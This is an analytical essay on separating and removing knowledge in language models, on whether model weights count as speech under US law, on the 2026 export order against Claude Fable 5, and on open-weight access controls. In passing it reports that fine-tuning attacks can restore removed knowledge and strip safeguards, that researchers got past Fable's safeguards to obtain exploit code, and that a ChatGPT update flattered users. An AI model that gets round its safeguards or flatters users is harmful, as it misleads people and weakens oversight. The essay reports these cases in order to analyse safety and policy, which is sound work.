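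The next model had 800 million weights. It learned from 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three other methods. Filtering required five separate models, one with none of the subjects and one for each subject. For LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they froze a filtered model and trained a small removable add-on for each subject. For MaxEnt, an unlearning method, they took a model trained on all the data and trained it further to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subjects.

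| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt seemed to remove knowledge best until the researchers fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. The other three methods resisted this fine-tuning much better. But O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as much text in their attack, and Roland and colleagues expect more fine-tuning to restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models.

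Scores varied widely by subject around the average of 0.54. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. LoRA's frozen model was never trained on the cybersecurity papers but scored 0.72 on them, so most of the remaining ability came from general text. Some of that ability is just familiarity with scientific English. The scores measure how well a model predicts text, not how much of the rest would help an attacker.

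LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this comparison, but two further experiments give some reason to prefer GRAM. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules, GRAM's virology score was 0.95, while LoRA's fell to 0.78 with all four add-ons. Because GRAM's four modules combine this well, a single training run gives 16 possible configurations.

In the other experiment, the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text and scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, which means much of that knowledge had got into the model. GRAM, which kept every module on for unlabelled text and let all the weights learn from it, scored 0.60. This fits the idea that modules already specialised in a subject absorb more of it. The result is probably the best argument for GRAM, because real labels are never complete. However, GRAM's score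 rose to 0.76 after fine-tuning, and the researchers leave non-random labelling errors to future work. A classifier's errors are unlikely to be random, because it is more likely to miss unusual descriptions of a pathogen.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They report results with virology kept and the other three subjects removed.

| Weights | Removed: filtering | Removed: GRAM | After fine-tuning: filtering | After fine-tuning: GRAM |
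|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and both removed relatively more as the models grew. But the fine-tuning attack used the same 500,000 tokens at every size. If the training data grew in proportion to the weights, that was about a fifth of what the smallest model had seen on each subject but only 0.2 per cent for the largest. Some of the apparent gain in resistance therefore comes from a relatively weaker attack. Roland and colleagues also point out that in absolute terms the larger models are still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they are supposed to lack.

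Nobody has yet tested GRAM on a model after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training might strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The largest model tested is about 1/560 the size of Kimi K3.

### Separable does not mean readable

A developer can delete the virology module without understanding its weights. Roland and colleagues note that GRAM controls which weights learn from which text but places "no constraints on the representations learned within each partition". People infer what the module contains from the text it was trained on, rather than by reading its weights.

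This inference is incomplete because the module may have absorbed things from unlabelled text that nobody would have called virology, and the core may still hold some virology. Researchers run tests and try fine-tuning to find out how much, as they do with any other model. They start with better evidence than they would have for an ordinary model, because they know which labelled text the core could learn from.

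Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, took separation much further. They trained a billion-weight model on Wikipedia so that each of the roughly six million articles could be removed separately. Every MLP layer has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. A random number generator uses an article's title to pick 100 neurons from the pool, and only those and the shared neurons are on while the model learns from that article. Facts that appear in many articles end up mostly in the shared neurons, while facts found in only one article end up mostly in its 100, where few other articles interfere with them.

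When the researchers replaced an article's neurons with those of the most similar article, the model largely lost the facts found only in the original article but kept those that also appeared in others. They also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. After they turned off the books' neurons, the model relearned the books no faster than a model that had never seen them. By contrast, ten steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo an ordinary unlearning method.

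But individual neurons in this design should be very hard to read. With six million articles and 100 neurons per article, each neuron serves about 75,000 articles that have nothing in common except a random number, so a researcher who looked at what activates one would find no common theme. The researcher could use an article's title to locate the neurons that store its knowledge, but not to read what they store.

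Because articles share neurons, permanently deleting one article's neurons also removes some that other articles use. Any two articles have 1.25 neurons in common on average, so one deletion removes only about 1 per cent of every other article's neurons, but after 80 random deletions only about 37 per cent of the pool would be left. Switching the neurons off avoids this permanent loss, but anyone who has the weights and knows the title can switch them on again.

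Knowledge can also be readable without being separable. For example, Vigouroux and Sharkey found the CSS parts but could not simply delete them. Similarly, training a weight-sparse model makes its circuits easier to follow but does not give each subject its own place.

### Facts that people can look up and edit

Some researchers want models to keep facts outside the weights, as ordinary text. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark the facts in Wikipedia and copy them into a database of 54.6 million entries. Each entry gives a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. They then trained a new model on text containing these values, but ignored its errors in predicting them. This training did little to make the model memorise the values, and it learned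 to retrieve them from the database instead.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, removed the requirement that every fact fit this form. Their model looks up a fact in four steps:

1. It writes a marker showing that it needs a fact.
2. The system takes the model's activation vector at the marker and finds the closest match among the vectors in the store.
3. It pastes the short piece of text attached to that vector into what the model is writing.
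4. The model carries on from there.

Each piece of text links to its source document. The largest store has about 2.2 billion entries, taken from Wikipedia and educational web pages. The model itself has 360 million weights, but on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions, it did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To find out how much knowledge the weights still held, Feldman and colleagues prevented the model from using the store, then compared the model with an ordinary one of the same size, trained on the same text.

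| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Without the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Most of the difficult facts were evidently in the store. But without the store, the model still completed a third of the T-REx statements correctly, and its biographies were more accurate than the ordinary model's. The model may have memorised some facts anyway, and it could guess others from the wording.

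People can list the contents of the store, which nobody can do with weights. Someone worried about a pathogen can search for its name, read the entries and their sources, and delete them. When Feldman and colleagues deleted facts in a standard test of unlearning, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned them, and the model's other abilities did not decline.

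However, the vectors that determine when the model retrieves an entry are no more readable than other activations. The experiments also mostly concerned encyclopedic facts. A laboratory procedure depends on judgement and on the order of the steps, and it is unclear how much of that would end up in the store. Deleted entries are also easy to put back because the model is designed to use whatever text is in its store, whereas an attacker would have to fine-tune a filtered model or supply the missing text in each prompt.

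Companies might adopt such designs for reasons unrelated to safety. *KARLA* (2026) describes a model that answers from a database the user already has. The paper cites theoretical work suggesting that looking facts up is better than memorising them when each weight can hold only about 2 bits.

A separate store isn't necessarily readable, though. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) adds a large table to a transformer. A fixed formula selects rows from the table based on the last few words of the text. Anyone can work out which rows a phrase will select, but the rows contain vectors that the model learned in training, and different phrases can share a row.

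### Drexler's proposal

The most ambitious plan for a shared store of machine knowledge predates these experiments. Drexler (2021) argued in *Language for Intelligent Machines* that machines should be able to write things worth keeping as well as learn by reading. He proposed that they write in their own medium, quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), which replaces words with vectors and grammar with graphs (networks of points joined by links). A vector can express a finer shade of meaning than a word, and a graph can connect ideas in more ways than a sentence. According to *QNRs*, the full report on the proposal, machines could build large collections of these representations that serve as both a literature and a memory searchable by meaning.

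In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler writes that systems that have to act skilfully or converse fluently may still need opaque networks alongside a large shared store. GRAM gives each subject its own module but leaves all the knowledge in weights. Co-LMLM is closer to Drexler's plan because it moves facts into a store, though it keeps them as snippets of human text rather than in a new medium.

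One commenter on *QNR prospects* thought the proposal could lead to more comprehensible AI. Another asked for a short mathematical definition of a QNR and couldn't see how Drexler had defined a grammar for vectors that generalises logic and natural language. A QNR's expressiveness would also make it harder to read. People can read Co-LMLM's entries because they are ordinary text, whereas a QNR would gain precision by using vectors that have no exact equivalent in words. People could follow the links in a QNR store and delete parts of it, but they would need interpretability tools to find out what many of the entries meant.

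## Does the law treat weights differently because people cannot read them?

A laboratory procedure written in English is speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The government can restrict some dangerous texts, but it has to justify doing so. It is less clear what the government would have to justify if the same procedure existed only in a model's weights. Lawyers who argue about this start from three appeals court cases about software, decided from 1999 to 2001, in which it mattered that people can read source code.

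### Source code as speech

In the 1990s, US export rules covered encryption software both as source code and as object code, the compiled form that a processor runs. Posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle, which he wanted to publish as a paper, as two short C programs, and as instructions in English. He sued after the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three.

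Bernstein won in the district court and then, by two votes to one, before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The majority opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) relies heavily on what it described as source code's distinguishing feature, that it is "meant to be read and understood by humans". Cryptographers had testified that they use source code to explain methods to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and the government did not seriously dispute this. It argued instead that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine directly. The majority answered that source code can't do so until someone compiles it, and that in any case "one drop" of functionality does not remove the protection given to speech.

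The majority objected to the licensing system, but did not give Bernstein an unlimited right to publish code. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline once they had referred an application to the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle didn't involve any.

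In September 1999, less than five months after issuing the opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. That panel never ruled, so the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have cited it widely.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code without a licence but might need one for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. They said courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether a particular restriction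 is justified. At that stage, the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. The judges sent the case back to the lower court because the government had just amended its rules.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit appeals court agreed that a program can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting this one. Federal law banned DeCSS because it unlocked DVDs, regardless of what its code might teach a programmer. The judges compared it to a skeleton key and reasoned that the government can ban keys that open jail cells even if some of them have slogans engraved on them.

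A restriction of this kind must pass intermediate scrutiny. It has to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which applies when the government restricts speech because of its content, requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means.

The *Corley* judges also addressed readability. They said that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be speech, and that experienced programmers can read even object code. They considered it irrelevant how easily people can understand a work, as long as it conveys information to some human being. This condition is easier to meet than *Bernstein*'s "meant to be read", so someone arguing that weights are readable would probably prefer it.

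### The argument that weights are only instructions

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, applies these cases to AI. He argues that weights mainly tell a machine what to do, and that people do not use them to communicate with one another. He prints the source code of a toy model next to a set of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot understand the weights without running the model or doing "sophisticated computational analysis".

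He considers the objection that weights resemble scientific data. Raw seismograph readings are just as hard to understand, and the First Amendment may well protect those. He replies that people use seismograph readings to describe the world, but mostly use weights to run a model. This reply depends on how people use weights, so better interpretability tools would weaken it only if they changed that use.

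Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, restricting weights might violate the rights of people who need them to use a model. He compares this to a ban on selling a video game, which would be unconstitutional even though the game's object code is not speech. He thinks this exception rarely matters, since most people use models in the cloud. Second, someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still prevail if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest.

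In *Securing the Weights*, a conference paper in the University of Illinois repository, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also conclude that sharing weights is conduct rather than speech. They reason that weights are predominantly functional and that people do not communicate through them.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* relies more on unreadability, but combines it with the lack of a human author. It defends SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers or to take precautions that are nearly impossible with published weights. To decide whether conduct counts as expression, the Supreme Court has looked for an intention to convey a particular message and a good chance that the audience will understand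 it. The article argues that weights meet neither condition, because no human writes them or can read them.

As evidence that weights are unreadable, the article mentions that leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing power to begin to interpret one medium-sized model. This evidence is now dated, since researchers can describe much more of a model than they could in 2024. The article's point about authorship still holds, because training still sets the weights.

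### The argument for protection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, takes the other side. In a 2026 article with a section headed "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech", EFF argues that people need access to software tools, including language models, to express themselves freely, and that export controls are especially open to abuse when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards. It accepts that the dangers of advanced AI may justify limited regulation.

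In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the Commerce Department on the same side, warning that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue" (quoted in Rozenshtein). Researchers do use weights in this way. For example, one team can check another's claim about a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by opening the same file. The *Bernstein* court counted a similar use in favour of source code, noting that other cryptographers could compile a program and test it.

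Other writers begin with what models produce. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, starts from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which a majority of the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies have the same protection as newspapers when they choose what to show. The free speech group FIRE wants strict scrutiny for content-based limits on expression that people make with AI. In a paper presented in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, Corbin Barthold argues that the public has a right to receive a model's answers, whoever or whatever composed them. The law professor Peter Salib agrees that the First Amendment covers outputs to some extent, but thinks it gives them the same weaker protection as tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

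None of these arguments requires anyone to be able to read weights. If courts accepted Barthold's, for instance, the government could not ban a model just to stop people from reading the opinions in its output, even if no one could interpret any of its weights. The arguments also help users of closed models at least as much as people who want to publish weights, since people can receive a model's answers without having its weights.

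### Would *Bernstein* cover readable weights?

If interpretability research let a trained specialist read a large model's weights as a programmer reads C, *Bernstein*'s reasoning would fit weights better than it does now. Weights would still differ from source code in several ways.

| | Snuffle's source code | A large model's weights now | The same weights if specialists could read them |
|---|---|---|---|
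| Who chose the contents | Bernstein | A training program, from data that people selected | The same |
| Can specialists read it? | Yes | Only in part, with special tools | Yes |
| Do people use it to explain ideas? | Yes, according to the cryptographers | Rarely, apart from research on the model itself | Perhaps more often |
| Does it work as published? | No | Yes, with standard software | Yes |

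Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages, and Bernstein had left out a component it needed to encrypt anything. He was demonstrating an idea, and his code had almost no function until someone completed and compiled it. Kimi K3's weights would fill 5.6 billion pages at 500 numbers a page, and anyone with suitable computers can run them without reading any of them. Making the weights readable would add expressive content without removing any of that function.

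The added content may not be enough to protect weights as speech. Rozenshtein quotes an objection that the law professor Orin Kerr made to *Junger*. In Kerr's example, the designer of a new padlock can explain it best by handing it over, because the other person will learn more from taking it apart than from reading a book about it. That doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, robbing a bank would be speech about how to rob banks. Everything conveys information about itself, so conveying information can't be enough to qualify for protection.

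Kerr's objection works well against the claim that people should be free to publish weights because weights show how a model works. It works less well against readable weights, because a language model, unlike a padlock, also holds information about the rest of the world, such as facts about Texas. If specialists could read those facts directly in the weights, the file would be partly a machine and partly a reference book. A critic could reply that anyone who wants to share the facts can publish a list of them, which would plainly be speech. The majority in *Bernstein* rejected a similar reply. It observed that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, but that this would not justify making economists get official approval for theirs.

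How readable the weights are would matter here too. Most interpretability tools produce an explanation separate from the weights, such as a sentence about a neuron. That explanation is already speech, like the book about the padlock, but it doesn't make the weights a medium people use to write to each other. A few weights come closer to source code. When Bushnaq and colleagues edited one part of a small model by hand so that it would complete emoticons with a surprised face, they chose the new numbers to carry out an idea they could state, and another researcher could see from the edit what they had done. A court could extend *Bernstein* to an edit like that much more easily than to the millions of numbers around it.

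Even if courts decided that readable weights were speech, *Junger* and *Corley* suggest that the government could still restrict them because of what the weights do. It would have to show a real danger and avoid restricting much more than necessary. Under *Bernstein*'s reasoning, which courts need not follow, a licensing system would also need time limits and access to a judge. These protections are useful but much narrower than a general right to publish.

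Readability could also make some restrictions harder to defend. A regulator can now say that it restricts a model for its capabilities, and hardly anyone can say what the weights express. If officials could read a passage about a pathogen in the weights and cited it as their reason, they would be objecting to information, and a court might apply strict scrutiny. A restriction based on tests of what the model helps people do would be easier to defend.

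### Export rules and the order of June 2026

US export rules apply whether or not something is speech, unless a court strikes them down. In January 2025, the Commerce Department under Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. None of these criteria depended on whether people could read the weights.

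The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

The export regulations also have a general exclusion for software that is widely available. In the 1990s, the government withheld the equivalent exclusion from encryption software, which is why Bernstein needed a licence to put his code on the internet. The government could try to do the same with weights, and the courts would then probably have to decide whether weights are speech.

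On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department went further than the 2025 rule. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for general use. In a letter to Anthropic, the department required a licence before any foreign national could access either one, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

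The cause was a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that eight other models, including Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Both sides argued about what the model could do and who could use it, not about whether people could read its weights.

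The legal basis was new in several ways. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the January 2025 rule had covered weights but not models, so this seemed to be the first time the Commerce Department had controlled a whole model as technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. The department also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied its order to foreigners from every country.

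Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds another weakness in how the rules treat software. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Object code is exempt, even though a determined programmer can reconstruct source code from it. Fable's users see only its answers, not its source code or weights. The government might reply that a foreign company could distil a rival model from a huge number of answers. But if the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make sharing answers one.

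The argument concerns access to a model through the internet. According to the same essay, giving someone the weights probably does release technology. It cites Rozenshtein, who calls the weights the actual technology item. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something, and this definition does not obviously require the recipient to understand the information.

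A company could argue that weights are closer to object code, as Olah's comparison with a compiled program suggests. If a court agreed, the company could share them with a foreign engineer in California without a licence, although sending them abroad could still be an export. Making weights readable would undermine this argument, because they would then look more like source code. The same resemblance would help a publisher who claims a right to free speech.

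No court had the chance to rule on any of this. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada, sued the government over the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers. It also compared Fable and its answers to "informational materials", which a different law protects from trade sanctions.

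Three days later, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Legion then dropped its suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion.

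The department has not conceded that it overstepped. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, said in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The department could presumably send a similar letter to another company.

### Copyright and the contents of weights

For a different reason, courts in England and Germany have also considered what weights contain. In copyright cases, they had to decide whether a model's weights include copies of the works used in training. They gave opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

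In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it happened in Britain. Its main remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the weights available there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some time contained a copy of the work. Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs, but argued that they were still an infringing copy because training the model in Britain would have infringed its copyright. The judge rejected this argument and later allowed Getty to appeal on the point.

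*GEMA v OpenAI* concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular texts, but reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The regional court in Munich found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. It held that the weights were a copy, even though they contained the lyrics only as numerical values, because people could make the lyrics perceptible again with technical help. Germany's copyright exception for text and data mining did not apply, because the court regarded keeping the lyrics in the model as more than analysing them. OpenAI could still appeal.

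The Munich case was decided on whether the material could be recovered from the weights. The London case depended on whether the weights had ever contained a copy. Getty did not say that they had, so the judge did not need to work out how much recovery would prove it. The unreadability of the weights protected neither developer, which is unsurprising because nobody can read a song by looking at the numbers in a music file either.

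The Munich judges also did not require GEMA to identify which weights stored the lyrics. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a 1,500-character song might take up the capacity of about 750 weights. Interpretability would be more useful to a copyright owner whose lyrics a model has memorised but refuses to output. Even then, the owner would need to recover only one known text, which is much easier than listing everything the model has stored.

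## Would readable weights weaken the case for access controls?

While a songwriter suing a developer needs to recover only one known text from a model, a developer deciding whether to publish a powerful model's weights needs to know about anything dangerous in them, including things nobody has thought of. The argument for keeping such weights private is that developers lack this knowledge, the model may have harmful capabilities, people who hold the weights can remove its safeguards, and nobody can undo a release.

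Imagining two levels of success in interpretability research helps show which of these claims depend on unreadability. With partly readable weights, researchers find most, but not all, of what they search for. With completely readable weights, they have a full list of what the model has stored and can work out what the model could do with it. Complete readability is far off and may be impossible, but it is still a useful test because any reason for control that would hold even then doesn't depend on unreadability.

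### What would change and what would stay the same

Fully reading a model's weights tells people whether it has a capability they fear, but doesn't change what the model can do. Partial reading gives them a better estimate, mostly for subjects that someone has thought to search for.

If weights were completely readable, inspecting them could rule out a capability. But a clean result would cover only the model as its developer released it, because even a model trained on filtered text can use dangerous information that someone supplies. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suspect that a model that never learned a subject would be worse at finding and using such material, as human non-experts are, but they know of no direct test in large models. The programmer antirez, replying to Amodei on a personal blog, is more confident.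 A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and antirez considers this a strong protection if the model lacks training in the field. Researchers should test how well such a model can find and use outside material, because that determines how much assurance a certificate that a model knows no virology would give once the model can search the web.

Developers often put filters around a model to block dangerous requests, but people who run the model themselves can leave the filters out. Safeguards that developers train into the weights are only somewhat harder to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, even a fine-tuning attack of several thousand steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered to remove the safeguards.

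Interpretability could indirectly help developers remove knowledge from models. Casper and colleagues suggest studying models that never learned a subject, and using the results to design better ways of removing it from other models. If a developer could confirm that the knowledge was gone, it would matter much less that people could strip the model's safeguards.

Readable weights would not help a developer recall a model after releasing its weights. When the April 2025 update to ChatGPT flattered users, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone which model another was derived from, which helps them trace copies but not retrieve them.

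| Claim | If weights are partly readable | If weights are completely readable |
|---|---|---|
| The model may have harmful capabilities | A better estimate for subjects that people have searched for | A yes or a no, apart from what users add later |
| Nobody can rule them out by inspection | Still true, but with less doubt | False |
| People who hold the weights can remove safeguards | Still true, though developers may design stronger ones | Still true, but much less important if the dangerous knowledge is absent |
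| Nobody can undo a release | Still true | Still true, but with fewer surprises afterwards |

Other defences also depend on who holds the weights, whether or not anyone can read them. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, lists monitoring users and excluding bad actors. Both require a company to control users' access to the model.

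Some harms involve no hidden knowledge, because people already know without inspecting the weights that an image model can generate pictures of people. Casper's talk cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which found that offenders prefer open image models for making sexual images of children because they can run the models offline with little chance of detection.

### A clean model and a dangerous one

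In the earlier example with invented numbers, releasing a model brings benefits worth 4, a dangerous model would do damage worth 100, and the model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it without inspection therefore has an expected value of −1.

If an inspection shows that the model has no dangerous knowledge, release is worth close to 4 and the argument from ignorance fails. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". People who still wanted to restrict this model would need another reason, such as rivalry with China or the possibility that someone will teach it that knowledge. Teaching it would take some effort, and anyone who fine-tunes a model on dangerous papers must already have the papers, although the model might make them easier to use.

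If the inspection instead finds working instructions for growing a pandemic virus, release is worth −96. The case for control is then much stronger than it was when nobody knew, and it also applies to weights the developer never meant to publish. Antirez notes that a closed model is only a few terabytes, which one person with access could leak, and concludes that leaks are a greater danger than open releases. Whether or not that is right, a developer who knew what was in the file would have good reason to guard it better. Release might still be justified if the instructions add little to what is in libraries. The developer, now knowing what the problem is, could also train another model without that material and publish that one.

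Perfect inspection would mostly lead to more releases in this example, because 95 of the 100 models would pass, but it would mostly lead to fewer if 95 were dangerous. Better tools therefore may not strengthen the case for open weights. The February essay cites 2025 research in which the best closed models outperformed virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. If developers train open models of similar strength on unfiltered text, a good inspection will probably find a great deal of virology in them.

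### A model that people can only partly read

Over the next few years, weights will realistically be only partly readable. If an inspection that never raises false alarms finds nothing, whether that justifies release depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. The table uses the same benefit of 4 and initial 5 per cent chance as before.

| Damage if a dangerous model is released | Highest chance at which release breaks even | Share of dangerous models the inspection must catch |
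|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 99.2% |

In AuditBench, the agent found 22 per cent of hidden behaviours on average in the hardest models, and 87 per cent with the best tool in the easiest. If those rates held for dangerous knowledge, which is probably optimistic, 22 per cent would be just high enough to justify release for damage of 100, but even 87 per cent would be too low for damage of 1,000. Partial readability can therefore justify releasing a model whose misuse would cause serious but limited harm well before it can justify releasing one that might help cause a pandemic.

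In practice, people also disagree about the initial chance, the damage and the catch rate. Say that after an inspection, experts' estimates of the remaining chance run from 1 to 10 per cent, and everyone accepts a limit of 4 per cent. The weights stay private if the developer has to show that the chance is below the limit, but the developer may publish them if the government has to show that it is above. Better tools would narrow the range of estimates, so fewer cases would depend on who has the burden of proof.

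At present the developer usually decides whether to release a model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing. The company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release.

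Amodei wants mandatory tests to determine whether open models pose a greater risk, rather than deciding this in advance. Antirez, who disagrees with him about much else, also thinks that no company should judge the safety of its own model alone, and proposes an international organisation to assess models. Neither says how much evidence would be enough. Today, a rule that demanded proof of absence would amount to a ban on open weights, because nobody can supply that proof. A workable rule would have to specify the tests, how much effort testers should put into them, and what result counts as a pass.

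### Could reading be dangerous in itself?

The methods researchers used to find new chess ideas in AlphaZero and a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in a diagnostic model would also work on harmful knowledge. If researchers applied them to a model trained on viral genomes, they might learn something about pathogens that no biologist knows. Understanding how a safeguard works can also help someone remove it. Progress in interpretability could therefore become a reason to restrict access to some weights.

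However, anyone who has the weights can usually run the model, which is much easier than reading the weights. In the tests with invented biographies, asking the model directly also worked far better than using activation oracles. People who hold the weights can remove safeguards that stop the model from answering. For an ordinary language model, reading the weights would therefore add little to what a determined person can already get by asking.

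This reply is weaker for models that can't explain themselves in words. AlphaZero outputs chess moves and Evo 2 outputs DNA, so interpretability may be the only way to make some of their knowledge understandable to people. The reply is also weaker when people don't know what to ask. Developers would like a complete list of a model's knowledge because nobody can think of every question, and an attacker would find the list useful for the same reason. The list could also circulate without the weights, among people who never had access to the model.

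Companies already keep some findings private, partly to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies to a particular omission.

Restricting the most dangerous findings seems more reasonable than restricting the research. Security researchers often withhold the details of a software flaw until the maker has fixed it. But once weights are published, the developer can't fix the copies people already have, so it is unclear when the secrecy should end.

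### Releasing part of a model

Access controls could apply to only part of a model. If developers could confine knowledge of virology to a removable module, as GRAM does in experiments, they could publish the rest and reserve the module for vetted users. Özcan and colleagues suggest a related scheme for whole models, with stricter conditions for the most advanced ones and some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. They compare this to restricted medical databases.

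The developer would have to delete the module from the published file, since anyone with the weights can turn on a module that is only switched off. Giving the module to vetted laboratories as a file would be risky, because a single leak would let everyone who had downloaded the rest of the model complete their copy. It would be safer to run the complete model on the developer's own servers and let the laboratories use it there. The developer could then monitor their use and withdraw their access.

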